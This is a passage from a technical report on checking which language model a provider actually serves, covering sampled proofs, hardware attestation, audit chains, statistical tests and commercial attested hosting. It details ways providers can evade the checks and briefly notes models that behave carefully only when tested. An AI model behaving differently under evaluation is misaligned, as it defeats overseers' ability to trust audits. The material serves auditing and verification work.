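The scheme draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the processing of the prompt, the computation behind the generated text, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, a provider could hide cheating in a small part of the work. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generating the answer accounts for about 5% of the computation. A cheaper model could write the entire answer, and more than 90% of a single pool would still be correct.

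To guarantee a stricter limit, with less than 10% of each pool bad, the provider needs 2,073 samples, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long.

In a second mode, an outside party supplies the random numbers after the provider has committed to the record. This mode allows for 2³⁰ attempts and a failure chance of 2⁻²⁰, so it needs only 51 samples from each of the three pools, or 153 in all. But the proof convinces only those who trust that the random numbers came after the commitment.

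### A slow proof for a small model

Song ran both modes on Qwen3-0.6B:

| | 315 samples | 153 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the draw | Hash computed by the provider | Outside party |
| GPU | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | RTX 6000D |
| Proving time | 3,752 s | 450 s |
| Total time with preparation | 3,878 s | 570 s |
| Proof size | 150 MB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 12.0 s | 10.8 s |

The faster proof used fewer samples, a better GPU and a newer proof method, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The written argument for zero knowledge covers the older method but is still incomplete for the newer one, so the 450-second proof is not yet known to keep the weights secret.

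Even this proof took about 100 times as long as the answer, and the 315-sample proof took about 1,000 times as long for a text of 152 tokens. FlashProve proved 24 texts on a model hundreds of times larger in about half the time the 153-sample proof took. FlashProve used a much more powerful GPU, and a small model is the worst case for sampling because the number of samples doesn't grow with the model. Still, nobody has yet shown that sampling this way takes less computing than proving the whole computation. A provider could prove only about 1% of its answers without more than doubling its computing bill.

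The preprint's tests were weaker for its largest models. A proof for a 4-billion-parameter model used only six samples. A test of a 30-billion-parameter model revealed some of the weights and did not connect the record to the answer the customer received.

### Which cheats the checks notice

Another experiment on Qwen3-0.6B measured how much of the computation counts as bad under various cheats. The guarantee applied only if the provider cheated in at least half of a pool.

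| Cheat | Computation saved | Bad share, each step alone | Bad share, looking back three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 21% | 82.4% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | Not stated | 68.1% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights (simulated) | Not stated | 68.1% | 100% |
| Simplified weight matrices | 43% | 68.1% | 100% |
| Every second layer skipped | 38% | 22.7% | 97.3% |
| The same, with zeros in the record | 38% | 0.011% | 98.7% |
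| Attention limited to 16 tokens | 8–41% | 7.8% | 100% |

Any matrix times zero is zero, so a provider that skips a layer can record zeros for it and each multiplication will look correct. Song closes this loophole by counting a step as bad if anything it depends on, up to three steps back, is bad.

Two things weaken this result. Elsewhere the preprint gives the bad share for the trick with zeros as 38%, which is below the limit, rather than 98.7%. The 315-sample proof also looked back only one step, and looking back three would take roughly ten times as much computation. On the other hand, skipping every second layer ruins the answers, so customers would notice.

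In a separate test with only 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones. The attacks included 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a shortened context and a changed hidden prompt.

### What still gets through

Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the work in every answer and still pass. The formula suggests that this would be very hard in practice, since 105 samples almost never miss a fault that affects 49% of a pool. Smaller faults are a bigger risk. If 10% of a pool is bad, 105 samples miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider that computes its own draw can make that many attempts with little compute. An outside draw prevents these retries, and its 51 samples per pool would catch the same fault 99.5% of the time.

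In long conversations, a provider can skip some computation without any sample detecting it. Attention gives tiny weights to most earlier tokens, and leaving those tokens out changes the result by less than the rounding error. In an experiment that used perfect knowledge of these attention weights, a provider could skip 12 to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52 to 55% at 32,768. Recording one more number per attention head reduced these figures to 6 to 8% and 33 to 37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to ignore, so it would skip less.

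A more elaborate trick replaces the model's stored information about the earlier text with zeros from an early layer upward. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4% counted as bad. The preprint excludes the trick on the grounds that nobody would use it except to fool the checks. That is a weak reason when the provider is the suspected cheat, although the trick may damage the answers too much to be useful, which nobody has measured.

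The first version also excludes log probabilities and customer-chosen sampling settings such as temperature. Developers routinely use both and would have to give them up to get a proof.

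## Can an auditor show that the served model is the one that was evaluated?

Even a perfect proof that committed weights produced an answer does not show that anyone has tested those weights. Developers publish safety evaluations and benchmark scores with their models. Each result describes the weights and configuration tested on a particular day, but readers assume it applies to whatever model the API is serving.

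In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that none of nine developers with public APIs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one in its safety documents. Seven published quantitative safety results, and all nine offered dated or versioned model names. Only two kept a central list of which dated version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several different models since May 2024.

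Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how this can affect an audit. Language models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth kept its name and still favored founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk by about a fifth. One model isn't enough to show how common such changes are. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs over 13 months, so the old audit was still right about the direction of the bias, but its estimate of the size was out of date.

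### Three links

To rely on an evaluation, a customer needs an unbroken chain:

1. The auditor identifies the model by a hash or commitment that covers its weights and configuration.
2. An attestation or a cryptographic proof shows that this model produced the evaluation result.
3. Each served answer comes with evidence that carries the same identifier.

Without the second link, a developer could publish an invented score next to a genuine hash. Without the third, it could submit one model for testing and serve another.

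South, Camuto and colleagues built an early chain of this kind in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer publishes an evaluation score, a proof of that score and a hash of the secret weights. A customer who later doubts an answer can demand a proof for it that contains the same hash. The method worked only for tiny models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds.

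### Testing and serving in protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed all three links for trusted hardware. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. Both encrypt their material for a TEE, which does the following:

1. If the developer needs a smaller copy of the model, a TEE quantizes it and signs a statement with the hashes of the original and the copy.
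2. A TEE runs the auditor's code and questions on the model in a sandbox. It signs the overall result together with hashes of the model, code and questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
3. For serving, a TEE fetches this statement and stops if the model it has loaded has a different hash. With every answer, it signs a statement that connects the model, prompt, answer and test result.

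A user who received a harmful answer could show the last statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, so the researchers had to compress the weights to 4 bits. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7 because it compares the GPU with a processor running without the enclave. A GPU with confidential computing would remove most of the extra cost.

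The quantization step is a weak point in the design. On MMLU, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could read. The TEE's signature proves that the 4-bit copy was made from the 16-bit model, but not that the two behave alike. If a developer has the 4-bit copy audited and serves the 16-bit model, customers have to trust that they do.

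### PAL\*M and the history of a model

Attestable Audits starts with a finished model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) extends attestation back to the training data. The system runs on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100. It attests how a dataset was prepared, how often certain features occur in it, and how a model was trained, fine-tuned, quantized or tested. It also attests single answers and whole chat sessions.

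For each operation, PAL\*M hashes all the inputs and outputs, and the processor signs the hashes together with the operation's name. This signed statement also includes the GPU's own attestation. For fine-tuning, the hashes cover the model before and after, the tokenizer, the data and the training settings. For a test, they cover the model, the tokenizer, the questions and the score. For a chat session, they cover the model, the tokenizer, the latest question and answer, and the conversation so far. An auditor can then check that the fine-tuned model is the one that was tested and the one that answered the customer, even if the weights and data stay secret.

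Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the host could alter a record between hashing and training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, which would give an ordinary running hash a different value every time. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers in a finite field, where order doesn't affect the product.

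In a field of 101 elements, three records with the values 7, 12 and 30 multiply to 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. The order of the records doesn't affect the result. If the host changes the last record's value to 31, the result is 79. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime and hashes each record together with its position, so the host can't return record 5 when the program requests record 8.

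The researchers compared running times on the same confidential machine with and without these measurements, so the increases below come on top of the cost of confidential computing:

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1 8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
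| Testing Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Single-answer proof, Llama-3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1 8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the extra time is less than 11% of the total for common operations. Even by that measure, the MMLU test and the chat session slightly exceed 11%. The single answer took three times as long mainly because the program hashed 15 GB of weights for it. A server could instead hash the weights once on loading and spread that time over every answer until the next restart.

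The definitions for tests and chats have no separate entry for a hidden prompt or sampling settings. These would have to be part of the measured virtual machine, and the auditor would have to compare the test machine with the one that serves customers. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a formal verification tool but left out physical attacks on the hardware, such as the one that exposed signing keys in 2025. They also assumed that the model fits in the memory of one GPU.

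### Proving a score without trusting a chip

*zkLLMPoT* replaces the hardware in the second link with a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor first says what it will measure and which values would pass. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts. Finally, the developer runs the committed model on those texts and proves the score.

The model needs to be fixed before its developer learns the test texts, because a developer that knew them could tune the model to them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the model is fixed before the audit, and its guarantee does not hold if the owner can change the model after learning the test set.

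The score is computed from the probabilities the model gives to tokens. It can measure how well the model predicts a specialized text, how differently it treats two groups, or how likely it is to refuse a request. For 512 tokens, proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, not measurements of a complete proof for a real model.

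If proving time grew in proportion to the amount of text, a test of 1,000 passages on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours on one A100. That is practical for a test a developer runs once per release, whereas proofs of ordinary answers have to be repeated for every customer. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which adapts Attestable Audits to funding decisions, still called such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Sable and FlashProve have since proved runs of models that large, though not evaluations.

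A bigger limitation is that *zkLLMPoT* scores texts the auditor supplies, whereas many safety evaluations require the model to write long answers or use tools, and a person or another model then judges the result. The proof also covers only an integer copy of the model, so serving the floating-point original would break the chain at the third link.

The third link needs its own proof for later answers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes such a proof for a bank that has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The proof contains the commitment to that model, but the auditor has to check separately that the deployed system is intact.

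### Three ways to break the chain

Suppose an auditor sends a model a set of dangerous requests on Monday, and the model refuses 99% of them. The auditor publishes the result with a hash of the weights.

If a provider adds a line to the hidden prompt telling the model to be more helpful, the refusal rate may change even though the hash of the weights stays the same. Anthropic's word limit in Claude Code's prompt lowered one evaluation score in this way.

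The refusals may also depend on a separate safety filter. If the filter runs outside the measured machine, it can fail or the provider can loosen it without invalidating any attestation of the main model. Attesting the filter as well solves this problem only if the provider can show that every request goes through it.

In the last case, a developer acting in good faith finds a serious flaw an hour after the test and releases corrected weights. Customers can see that the new hash has no test result. The chain has worked as intended, but they now have to choose between a tested model with a known flaw and an untested one without it.

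A model can also behave differently in tests and in deployment when nothing about it has changed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) is about models that detect when they are being tested. It recommends that evaluation reports record the model version and sampling settings, which guards against hidden updates. But a model that behaves carefully only during tests has the same hash during tests and in deployment, so an auditor has to look for the difference in its behavior.

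### Which changes call for a new test?

A strict rule would require a new evaluation whenever any measured hash changed. Providers update their serving software often, and most updates probably have little effect on safety. A full evaluation with expert testers can take weeks, so a provider under this rule might put off security fixes.

At the other extreme, an auditor who tested only the weights would miss changes to hidden prompts, filters, routing, tool access or the amount of reasoning. Abraham and Bucknall object that current governance rules focus on the weights even though many changes happen elsewhere. They propose requiring disclosure or a new evaluation when there is a change in what the model can do, a measurable shift in its behavior, or a change to an important component.

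These triggers work best together. When a listed component changed, the provider could run a short fixed test in a TEE and publish the signed result. A result outside an agreed range would require the full evaluation. The short test would miss rare problems, so changes to weights or safety filters should probably require further testing whatever its result.

At present, whether an auditor can show this depends largely on the provider. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act assumes an audit remains informative until somebody declares a change. If the regulator can't tell whether the certified system is still running, it must either repeat audits on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. Facchini would instead require providers to announce model changes and attach a version record to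 every response. That record would still be the provider's claim unless hardware attestation or a proof backed it up.

An independent evaluator would be a better judge of which changes matter, because the provider has an interest in avoiding delays. But outside evaluators depend on the provider's permission too. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that could discourage benchmarking.

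### What the rules require

Existing rules more often require tests and documents than proof that the tested model is the one in use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. According to Facchini, no provider promises a full year's notice of model changes. The promised notice ranged from none to six months, and providers failed to give it in both cases that Facchini could check.

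The EU AI Act requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring for high-risk systems, and adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall criticize such frameworks for using terms like "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or repeat an evaluation.

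Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and China's rules for generative AI. Some cover malicious files in the supply chain, but none requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. Without that ability, customers can't tell whether an evaluation applies to the model that answered them. The comparison did not cover US state laws or private contracts between developers and evaluators, either of which could require more.

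## What does each method guarantee that the others do not?

No rule yet specifies how a provider should show customers which model answered, so customers, auditors and regulators have to choose what evidence to ask for. The table compares six kinds of evidence, assuming each works as designed. The overhead figures come from published systems.

| Method | What a good result establishes | One answer or the average? | Whom the user must trust | What the provider must do | Do closed weights stay secret? | Present cost |
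|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | The tested answers look like the reference model's | Average | Whoever supplies the reference | Nothing | Yes, but outsiders have no reference and can only look for changes | Under a dollar for a complete swap, possibly hundreds for a rare one |
| Signed hashes and receipts | Which files the publisher signed, or what the provider claimed about an answer | A receipt covers one answer, a file hash covers none | The provider, for everything it does with the files | Sign files and answers | Yes | Almost nothing |
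| Hardware attestation | Approved software loaded these weights on the machine that answered | One answer | The chip maker, the people who reviewed the code, and whoever guards the machine | Run open, measured software on suitable chips | Yes | A few percent of throughput if well tuned, a third or more if not |
| Full proofs | The committed weights produced this answer | One answer | The proof system and the program that checks it | Serve an integer version of the model and prove each answer | In FlashProve yes, in Sable no | Dozens of times the work of answering |
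| Spot checks by rerunning | Few answers, if any, came from something else | Average, although each checked answer gets its own result | The verifier and its copy of the model | Share full prompts and random seeds | No | Under a dollar for 299 answers |
| Sampled proofs | Most of the computation behind this answer followed the commitment | One answer, up to a permitted share of faults | The proof system, and in some versions the source of the random draw | Record each run and prove selected parts | FlashProve-Next aims for this, SLP does not | About 100 times the time to answer, on a small model |

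When the weights are closed, the user also needs someone who has examined the committed model, because a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong).

### One answer in twenty

Suppose a host advertises an open-weight model at 16-bit precision and answers 5% of requests, picked at random, with a 4-bit copy.

If 5% of a host's answers are bad, a verifier that judges each answer perfectly needs 59 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Real reruns come close to that accuracy. Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it may also reject up to 1% of honest answers, so an honest host could have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 checks. If the verifier makes 130 checks and allows up to three failures, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 5% whether the host is honest or not. This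 requires rerunning about 39,000 tokens, which costs cents.

Tests that use only the text need far more answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested this kind of mixing. Its method, IRIS, prompts a model for random digits or coin flips, which language models produce with characteristic biases, and counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. An audit of 80 queries detected the substitution only 11% of the time when another model supplied 5% of the replies, and 85% of the time when it supplied 30%. These figures exclude the pairs of models that were hardest to distinguish, and most of the substitutes were probably easier to detect than a 4-bit copy would be.

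The study also gives a much lower figure, about 64 queries for a 5% share, but this measures only how reliably mixed samples score higher than honest ones. It doesn't show how many queries a tester would need to justify accusing a host at a fixed risk of false alarm.

The number of queries a tester needs depends on how distinctive the substitute's answers are. If the substitute often gives answers that the real model almost never gives, each such answer is strong evidence, and the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of substituted answers. Otherwise it is proportional to 1/ε², as with Gao's test. If 5% of answers are substituted, the tester needs 20 times as many queries as for a complete swap in the first case and 400 times as many in the second.

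A 4-bit copy usually answers much like the original, so it is safer to assume that the test needs 400 times as many answers as the 250 Gao and colleagues used in their main experiment. That is 100,000 answers, or about $370 at the price of their most expensive audit. With so many answers, the test would probably also flag harmless rounding differences between honest hosts.

A large model may be easier to test than a small one. Zhang and colleagues ran a simple text classifier on answers released by Gao and colleagues. It perfectly separated a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the original, but did little better than guessing for the 8-billion-parameter version.

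Signed hashes would not reveal the substitution, no matter how many answers the host gave, because the host has correctly signed files on its disk and can name the 16-bit weights on every receipt. But one receipt in twenty would be false, so a customer who exposed one by rerunning the answer would have signed evidence for a complaint.

With attestation, the customer's software would refuse to connect to the 4-bit server and never send it a question, provided the software accepts only the 16-bit version. If the host assigns whole sessions to servers at random, the first refusal would come at the 20th session on average.

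A full proof would fail on the first answer from the 4-bit copy that differed from the real model's. The host could run the real model afterwards and prove that run, but the proof would not match the text the customer received. If the two models' texts were identical, the proof would pass and the customer would have lost nothing. The host would also gain little from using the 4-bit copy, because a proof takes dozens of times as much computation as an answer, and the copy saves only part of the computation on one answer in twenty.

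If the host had to prove every answer, FlashProve-Next would almost certainly reject the first 4-bit answer too, because 4-bit weights push the bad share of the computation well above FlashProve-Next's 50% limit. But proving every answer still takes too much computation. If an outsider picks 1% of the answers after delivery and the host proves only those, the customer again needs 59 proofs, which would take about 5,900 answers to collect.

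### A little cheating in every answer

The host could also take 5% of the tokens in every answer from the 4-bit copy. A full proof would fail if any of those tokens broke the sampling rule. FlashProve-Next isn't guaranteed to catch this, because its default limits allow just under half of the tokens to break the rule. Song acknowledges the gap and notes that the host would have to keep both models in memory and could save at most the permitted share of the cost.

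A provider can set stricter limits if it accepts slower proofs. A limit of 30% takes 615 samples instead of 315 and nearly doubles the proving time, and a limit of 20% takes 981 samples and roughly triples it. By the same formula, a limit of 5% would take about 4,200 samples.

Even then, the guarantee would not cover a host that runs the right model in full but forces one wrong token into a 500-token answer, which could turn a yes into a no. A single draw of 105 tokens would find the wrong token about 19% of the time, and a host that computes its own draw could keep redrawing until the sample missed it.

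SLP has a similar weakness when only one piece of the computation is wrong, because each proof in its Llama-2-70B test had a 3/161 chance of checking that piece. If the fault occurs in every run, Lim and Yong calculate that 37 audits give a 50% chance of finding it and 160 give a 95% chance. If it occurs in only 5% of runs, the verifier would need about 3,200 audits for a 95% chance.

### A changed prompt and a bug

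Now suppose the host always uses the right weights but secretly adds an instruction to the hidden prompt. This affects every answer, so a verifier that reran only the first few with the old prompt would probably see a mismatch.

If an operator changed the committed prompt, the first FlashProve-Next proof after the change would fail, because every proof checks the full prompt. Attestation would reveal the change at the first connection if the measurement covers the prompt, but not if the operator can load a prompt after the measurement. A signed hash of the weights would remain valid, because it does not cover the prompt.

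Outside tests are fairly good at detecting instructions given to the model. With 100 prompts, the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues detected most instructions to ignore safety rules. An instruction that limits the length of answers is harder to detect if the test reads only the first 50 tokens.

A tester may also decide not to look for some changes. IRIS does not test for changes in temperature or reasoning effort, because a gateway that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them. But a provider that sells flat monthly subscriptions saves money when a model reasons less.

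Finally, suppose the weights and prompt are right but a bug makes the software pick a wrong token 1% of the time. Attestation would pass every time, because the approved program contains the bug. Full proofs would fail for more than 95% of 300-token answers.

FlashProve-Next's guarantee doesn't cover a fault this small, but 105 samples would still include a wrong token in about 65% of answers. After three proofs, the host would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one fail, and an honest host would then look for the cause. A rerun on software without the bug would also find the fault.

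Proofs catch a bug only when the server departs from the committed definition of the model. If the mistake is in the definition, such as an outdated chat template, every proof will pass.

### The right model and a good answer

Proofs and attestation can establish that the provider ran what it committed to, but not that the result was any good. When Lim and Yong converted TinyLlama to whole numbers for their proofs, they first limited the running result that passes from layer to layer to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. They fixed this by allowing about 24 bits. A proof could have been equally valid for either version.

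Song lists other problems that can occur even when a proof is valid. The model may cut its reasoning short while following the committed prompt, or an outside tool may supply false information.

The wrong model can still give good answers. Cai and colleagues compared 8-bit copies with the originals on four benchmarks. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B scored within one point of the original on three of them and 3.7 points higher on the fourth, a set of difficult science questions. A customer who received answers from this copy instead of the promised original might not have noticed any loss. The 8-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter model did worse, scoring 15.2% on a set of math problems, compared with 20.4% for its original.

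Wu and colleagues also found little connection between how far a host's answers departed from DeepSeek's and how well the host did on the same kind of science questions. A customer who wants good answers therefore has to measure quality directly. Moonshot's vendor test does this with about 4,000 requests per host.

Tests measure what an API does, but they can't establish which model is behind it if the host adapts to them. IRIS publishes its prompts in full, and a host could easily recognize a request for "one uniformly random digit" and send it to the real model. The paper suggests keeping a private stock of similar prompts when secrecy matters, but a host may still recognize the type of request. Passing therefore shows only that the host answered the test requests properly.

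### Questions that need both

Tests can show that hosts differ without showing which one a customer should choose. Zhang and colleagues compared hosts serving the same open-weight model through OpenRouter, and their test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts. They attribute the differences to compression and low-level software. Attestation would show which hosts run the 16-bit weights and what software they use, and a benchmark would show whether the difference affects the answers.

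Both are also useful when a model seems to have got worse. Customers or testers have to notice the decline first. If the attested measurements changed on the same day, engineers know where to start looking. If they didn't, the cause is more likely to be a fault already in the software, a part of the service that nobody measures, or a change in what customers ask.

Zhou and colleagues point out that equality testing can't verify a bill. They describe CoIn, which builds a hash tree from fingerprints of the hidden reasoning tokens so that an outsider can check the count. It caught up to 94.7% of false counts and made-up reasoning, but it can't confirm that the promised model wrote the tokens. FlashProve-Next includes the token counts in the statement it proves. Even when the count is correct, the customer has to compare costs and results to judge whether the model needed 5,000 tokens of reasoning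 for a simple question.

These cases suggest that proofs would reduce what outsiders have to monitor but not replace monitoring. If every answer came with valid evidence, testers would no longer need 100,000 queries to look for rare model substitutions, or have to disguise their prompts so carefully. A provider could still treat test prompts differently, but the rule for doing so would have to be in the committed configuration, where an auditor could find it. A careful evaluation of one version would apply to every answer with the same identifier, so testers could spend their money on long tasks, tool use and rare failures.

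Someone would also have to track missing proofs because, as Lim and Yong note, a provider may refuse to answer an unfavorable challenge. If 5% of proofs never arrive and the provider blames outages, customers again have to trust the provider unless they agreed in advance how many missing proofs to tolerate.

### Would tests be enough?

There is a good case for relying on tests alone. Customers can start today without the provider's cooperation, which every other method in the table requires. Tests also cover problems that attestation misses, such as a bug in approved software.

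The worst cheating may be easy to detect, too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues cite, found that about 45.8% of endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. If a substitution is so slight that thousands of queries can't reveal it, the average customer probably loses little. It is hard to justify preventing such a small loss with proofs that cost dozens of times as much as the answers.

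Even if the average customer loses little, one bad answer in twenty can seriously harm the person who gets it, for example if it concerns a drug dose or a contract. Testing other answers cannot establish which model produced that one. Outside testers also have no reference to compare a closed model against, and they miss harm on subjects they didn't think to ask about, as might have happened with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

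The error rates of outside tests are less dependable than the averages suggest. In the main IRIS experiment, the false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% but reached 55.7% for one pair of models, and a stricter calculation lowered that maximum only to 39%. In another experiment, the researchers chose the number of queries to give a 90% chance of detecting substitution when 30% of answers were substituted, but they reached that target for only 17.8% of the pairs. A host accused on such evidence could reasonably dispute it.

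For an open-weight model used for everyday work, tests and occasional reruns are probably enough. A customer who depends on individual answers from a closed model needs evidence tied to each answer, and still has to test whether the answers are good.

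## Who offers verifiable serving, and what does their evidence cover?

Several companies already attach hardware attestation to their answers, but they mostly market it as a privacy feature. Evidence about the machine and the software that reads a prompt can show that the prompt is kept secret, but showing which model answered also requires evidence about the weights. Customers often have to verify the weights themselves.

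### Phones before APIs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, was the first large deployment of attested inference. It runs AI requests that are too demanding for the phone, including some to Siri. Apple publishes the software images that the servers run, and a phone sends its request only to a server that attests that it is running one of them. Outsiders can therefore inspect the software, but they have to trust Apple for the hardware because Apple makes the chips.

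Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing take a similar approach, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes all three as in production. Google's is harder to check because, as *OpenPcc* points out, its code is closed and Google offers no binary (the finished program) for inspection, so outsiders have nothing to compare its measurements with. The LessWrong essay says users of any private AI cloud still have to trust the chip maker, the outside companies that run parts of the network, and the systems that watch for abuse.

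Model identity hardly matters in services like Siri, where users don't pay for a named model and Apple doesn't advertise one. It matters more to a developer who pays for Kimi K2 by the token, because the provider could serve a different model.

### Hosts of open-weight models

Tinfoil, Phala, NEAR AI and Chutes are small companies that sell access to open-weight models on attested machines.

Tinfoil supplies client software that checks the attestation automatically. Its documentation also shows how to check a server image by hand. The user downloads the image, hashes it, and fetches the signed statement that GitHub stores for that hash. A Sigstore tool then confirms that the project's release process built the image. The statement also contains the measurements that a server running this image should report. Tinfoil's Modelwrap, described earlier, adds a hash of the disk volume that holds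 the weights. Of the four hosts, Tinfoil therefore has the clearest way to show customers which model is loaded.

Phala's client checks the server before it sends anything. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, the client requests a quote with a fresh random number and verifies it on the customer's own computer. If the customer has listed acceptable versions of the server's settings file, the client also confirms that the server uses one of them. A customer who provides no list learns much less, because a genuine machine can run any software.

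Phala returns a signed receipt with each response, but the attestation quote comes from Phala's gateway, which verifies the server that runs the model. The customer doesn't check the model server directly and has to rely on the gateway's code to do so.

NEAR AI publishes its settings files. Miller links to one whose name combines the model GLM-5.3-Flash with "W4AFP8", a label for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Customers can therefore find out about compression that an ordinary host might not mention. But unless the measured software also checks a hash, the server could load other files under the same name. The November break-in also showed that an unprotected administrative function could replace the weights after launch.

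Chutes offers a TEE mode that uses Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. Its documentation describes measured startup, remote attestation, an encrypted system disk, and a rule that only signed program images may run. These protections cover the machine and its programs, but they cover the weights only if the weights are part of a signed image or the measured settings include their hash.

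All four could give good evidence about a model, because the original weights are public, but their marketing is about confidentiality. Miller explains that Phala and similar hosts use TEEs to show that they keep their promise not to retain customers' data. When the gateway company OLLM (2025) announced that it would offer Phala's models, it promised users a "cryptographic proof of confidentiality".

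### Cohere's encrypted vaults

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, started selling an encrypted version of its Model Vault on September 16, 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the Model Vault as a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models for a single customer. The encrypted version is still in beta. Cohere told Kerner that it cost no more than the standard one, but the company's documentation now lists a separate price for it, per GPU per hour.

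Cohere's customers check the server with a small program from Cohere that they run themselves. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two versions of this check. If the server has an AMD processor, the program sends a fresh random number, checks the raw evidence itself and uses Nvidia's service only to check the GPU. If the server has an Intel processor, Intel's service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes, which the program then checks. In both versions, the program encrypts the question with a key that belongs to the attested machine, and it does not connect if any check fails.

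Cohere publishes the approved measurements as signed releases in a public repository. According to its documentation, the code is open source and anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. In September, Cohere still described opening the full serving stack as a plan. According to *OpenPcc*, nobody had managed such a rebuild at production scale by June, so Cohere's system would be an advance if an outsider confirmed the claim. Some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud company remains closed, according to Cohere's *Security Model*.

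The evidence is less clear about the model's weights. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that any change to the vault image, the model or the configuration changes the measurements. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the values customers can inspect, which cover the firmware, kernel, system disk, rules for what may run, serving software and GPU. No listed field contains the model's name or a hash of its weights.

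If the assurance is right, a swapped model would produce a different measurement, but the customer has to know which measurement belongs to which model. Each release lists several approved workloads, so a client that accepted any of them might also accept a vault running another approved model. A customer who cares about identity could record the vault's measurements on the first day, reject any others, and ask Cohere to explain every change. For an open model such as Qwen, Cohere could make this much easier by publishing the hash of the weights next to the measurement, for customers to compare with the developer's files.

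Cohere provides an attestation certificate with every response, which the customer can keep. Cohere says the certificate proves the policy, processor, GPU and software of the machine that served the request. The certificate is enough for the customer, whose encrypted connection ties the answer to that machine, but in a dispute it would be weaker evidence than a signed answer.

Cohere also slightly overstates what its repeated checks show when it says they reflect the machine's "current state", because the firmware and kernel measurements still date from startup. Cohere's servers do enforce a list of permitted programs and processes while running, which makes tampering after startup harder. An attacker who exploited a flaw in a permitted program might still get past this restriction.

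Cohere's *Supported Models* shows that the service is far from covering the strongest models. Each model runs on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, which is too little for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The open models come from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Phi, Qwen, Ministral and Devstral families. The list marks only one of Cohere's own standard models as generative, a programming model called North Mini Code. Most of the others search, sort or transcribe. Cohere says it will add larger models.

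### Attesting the messenger

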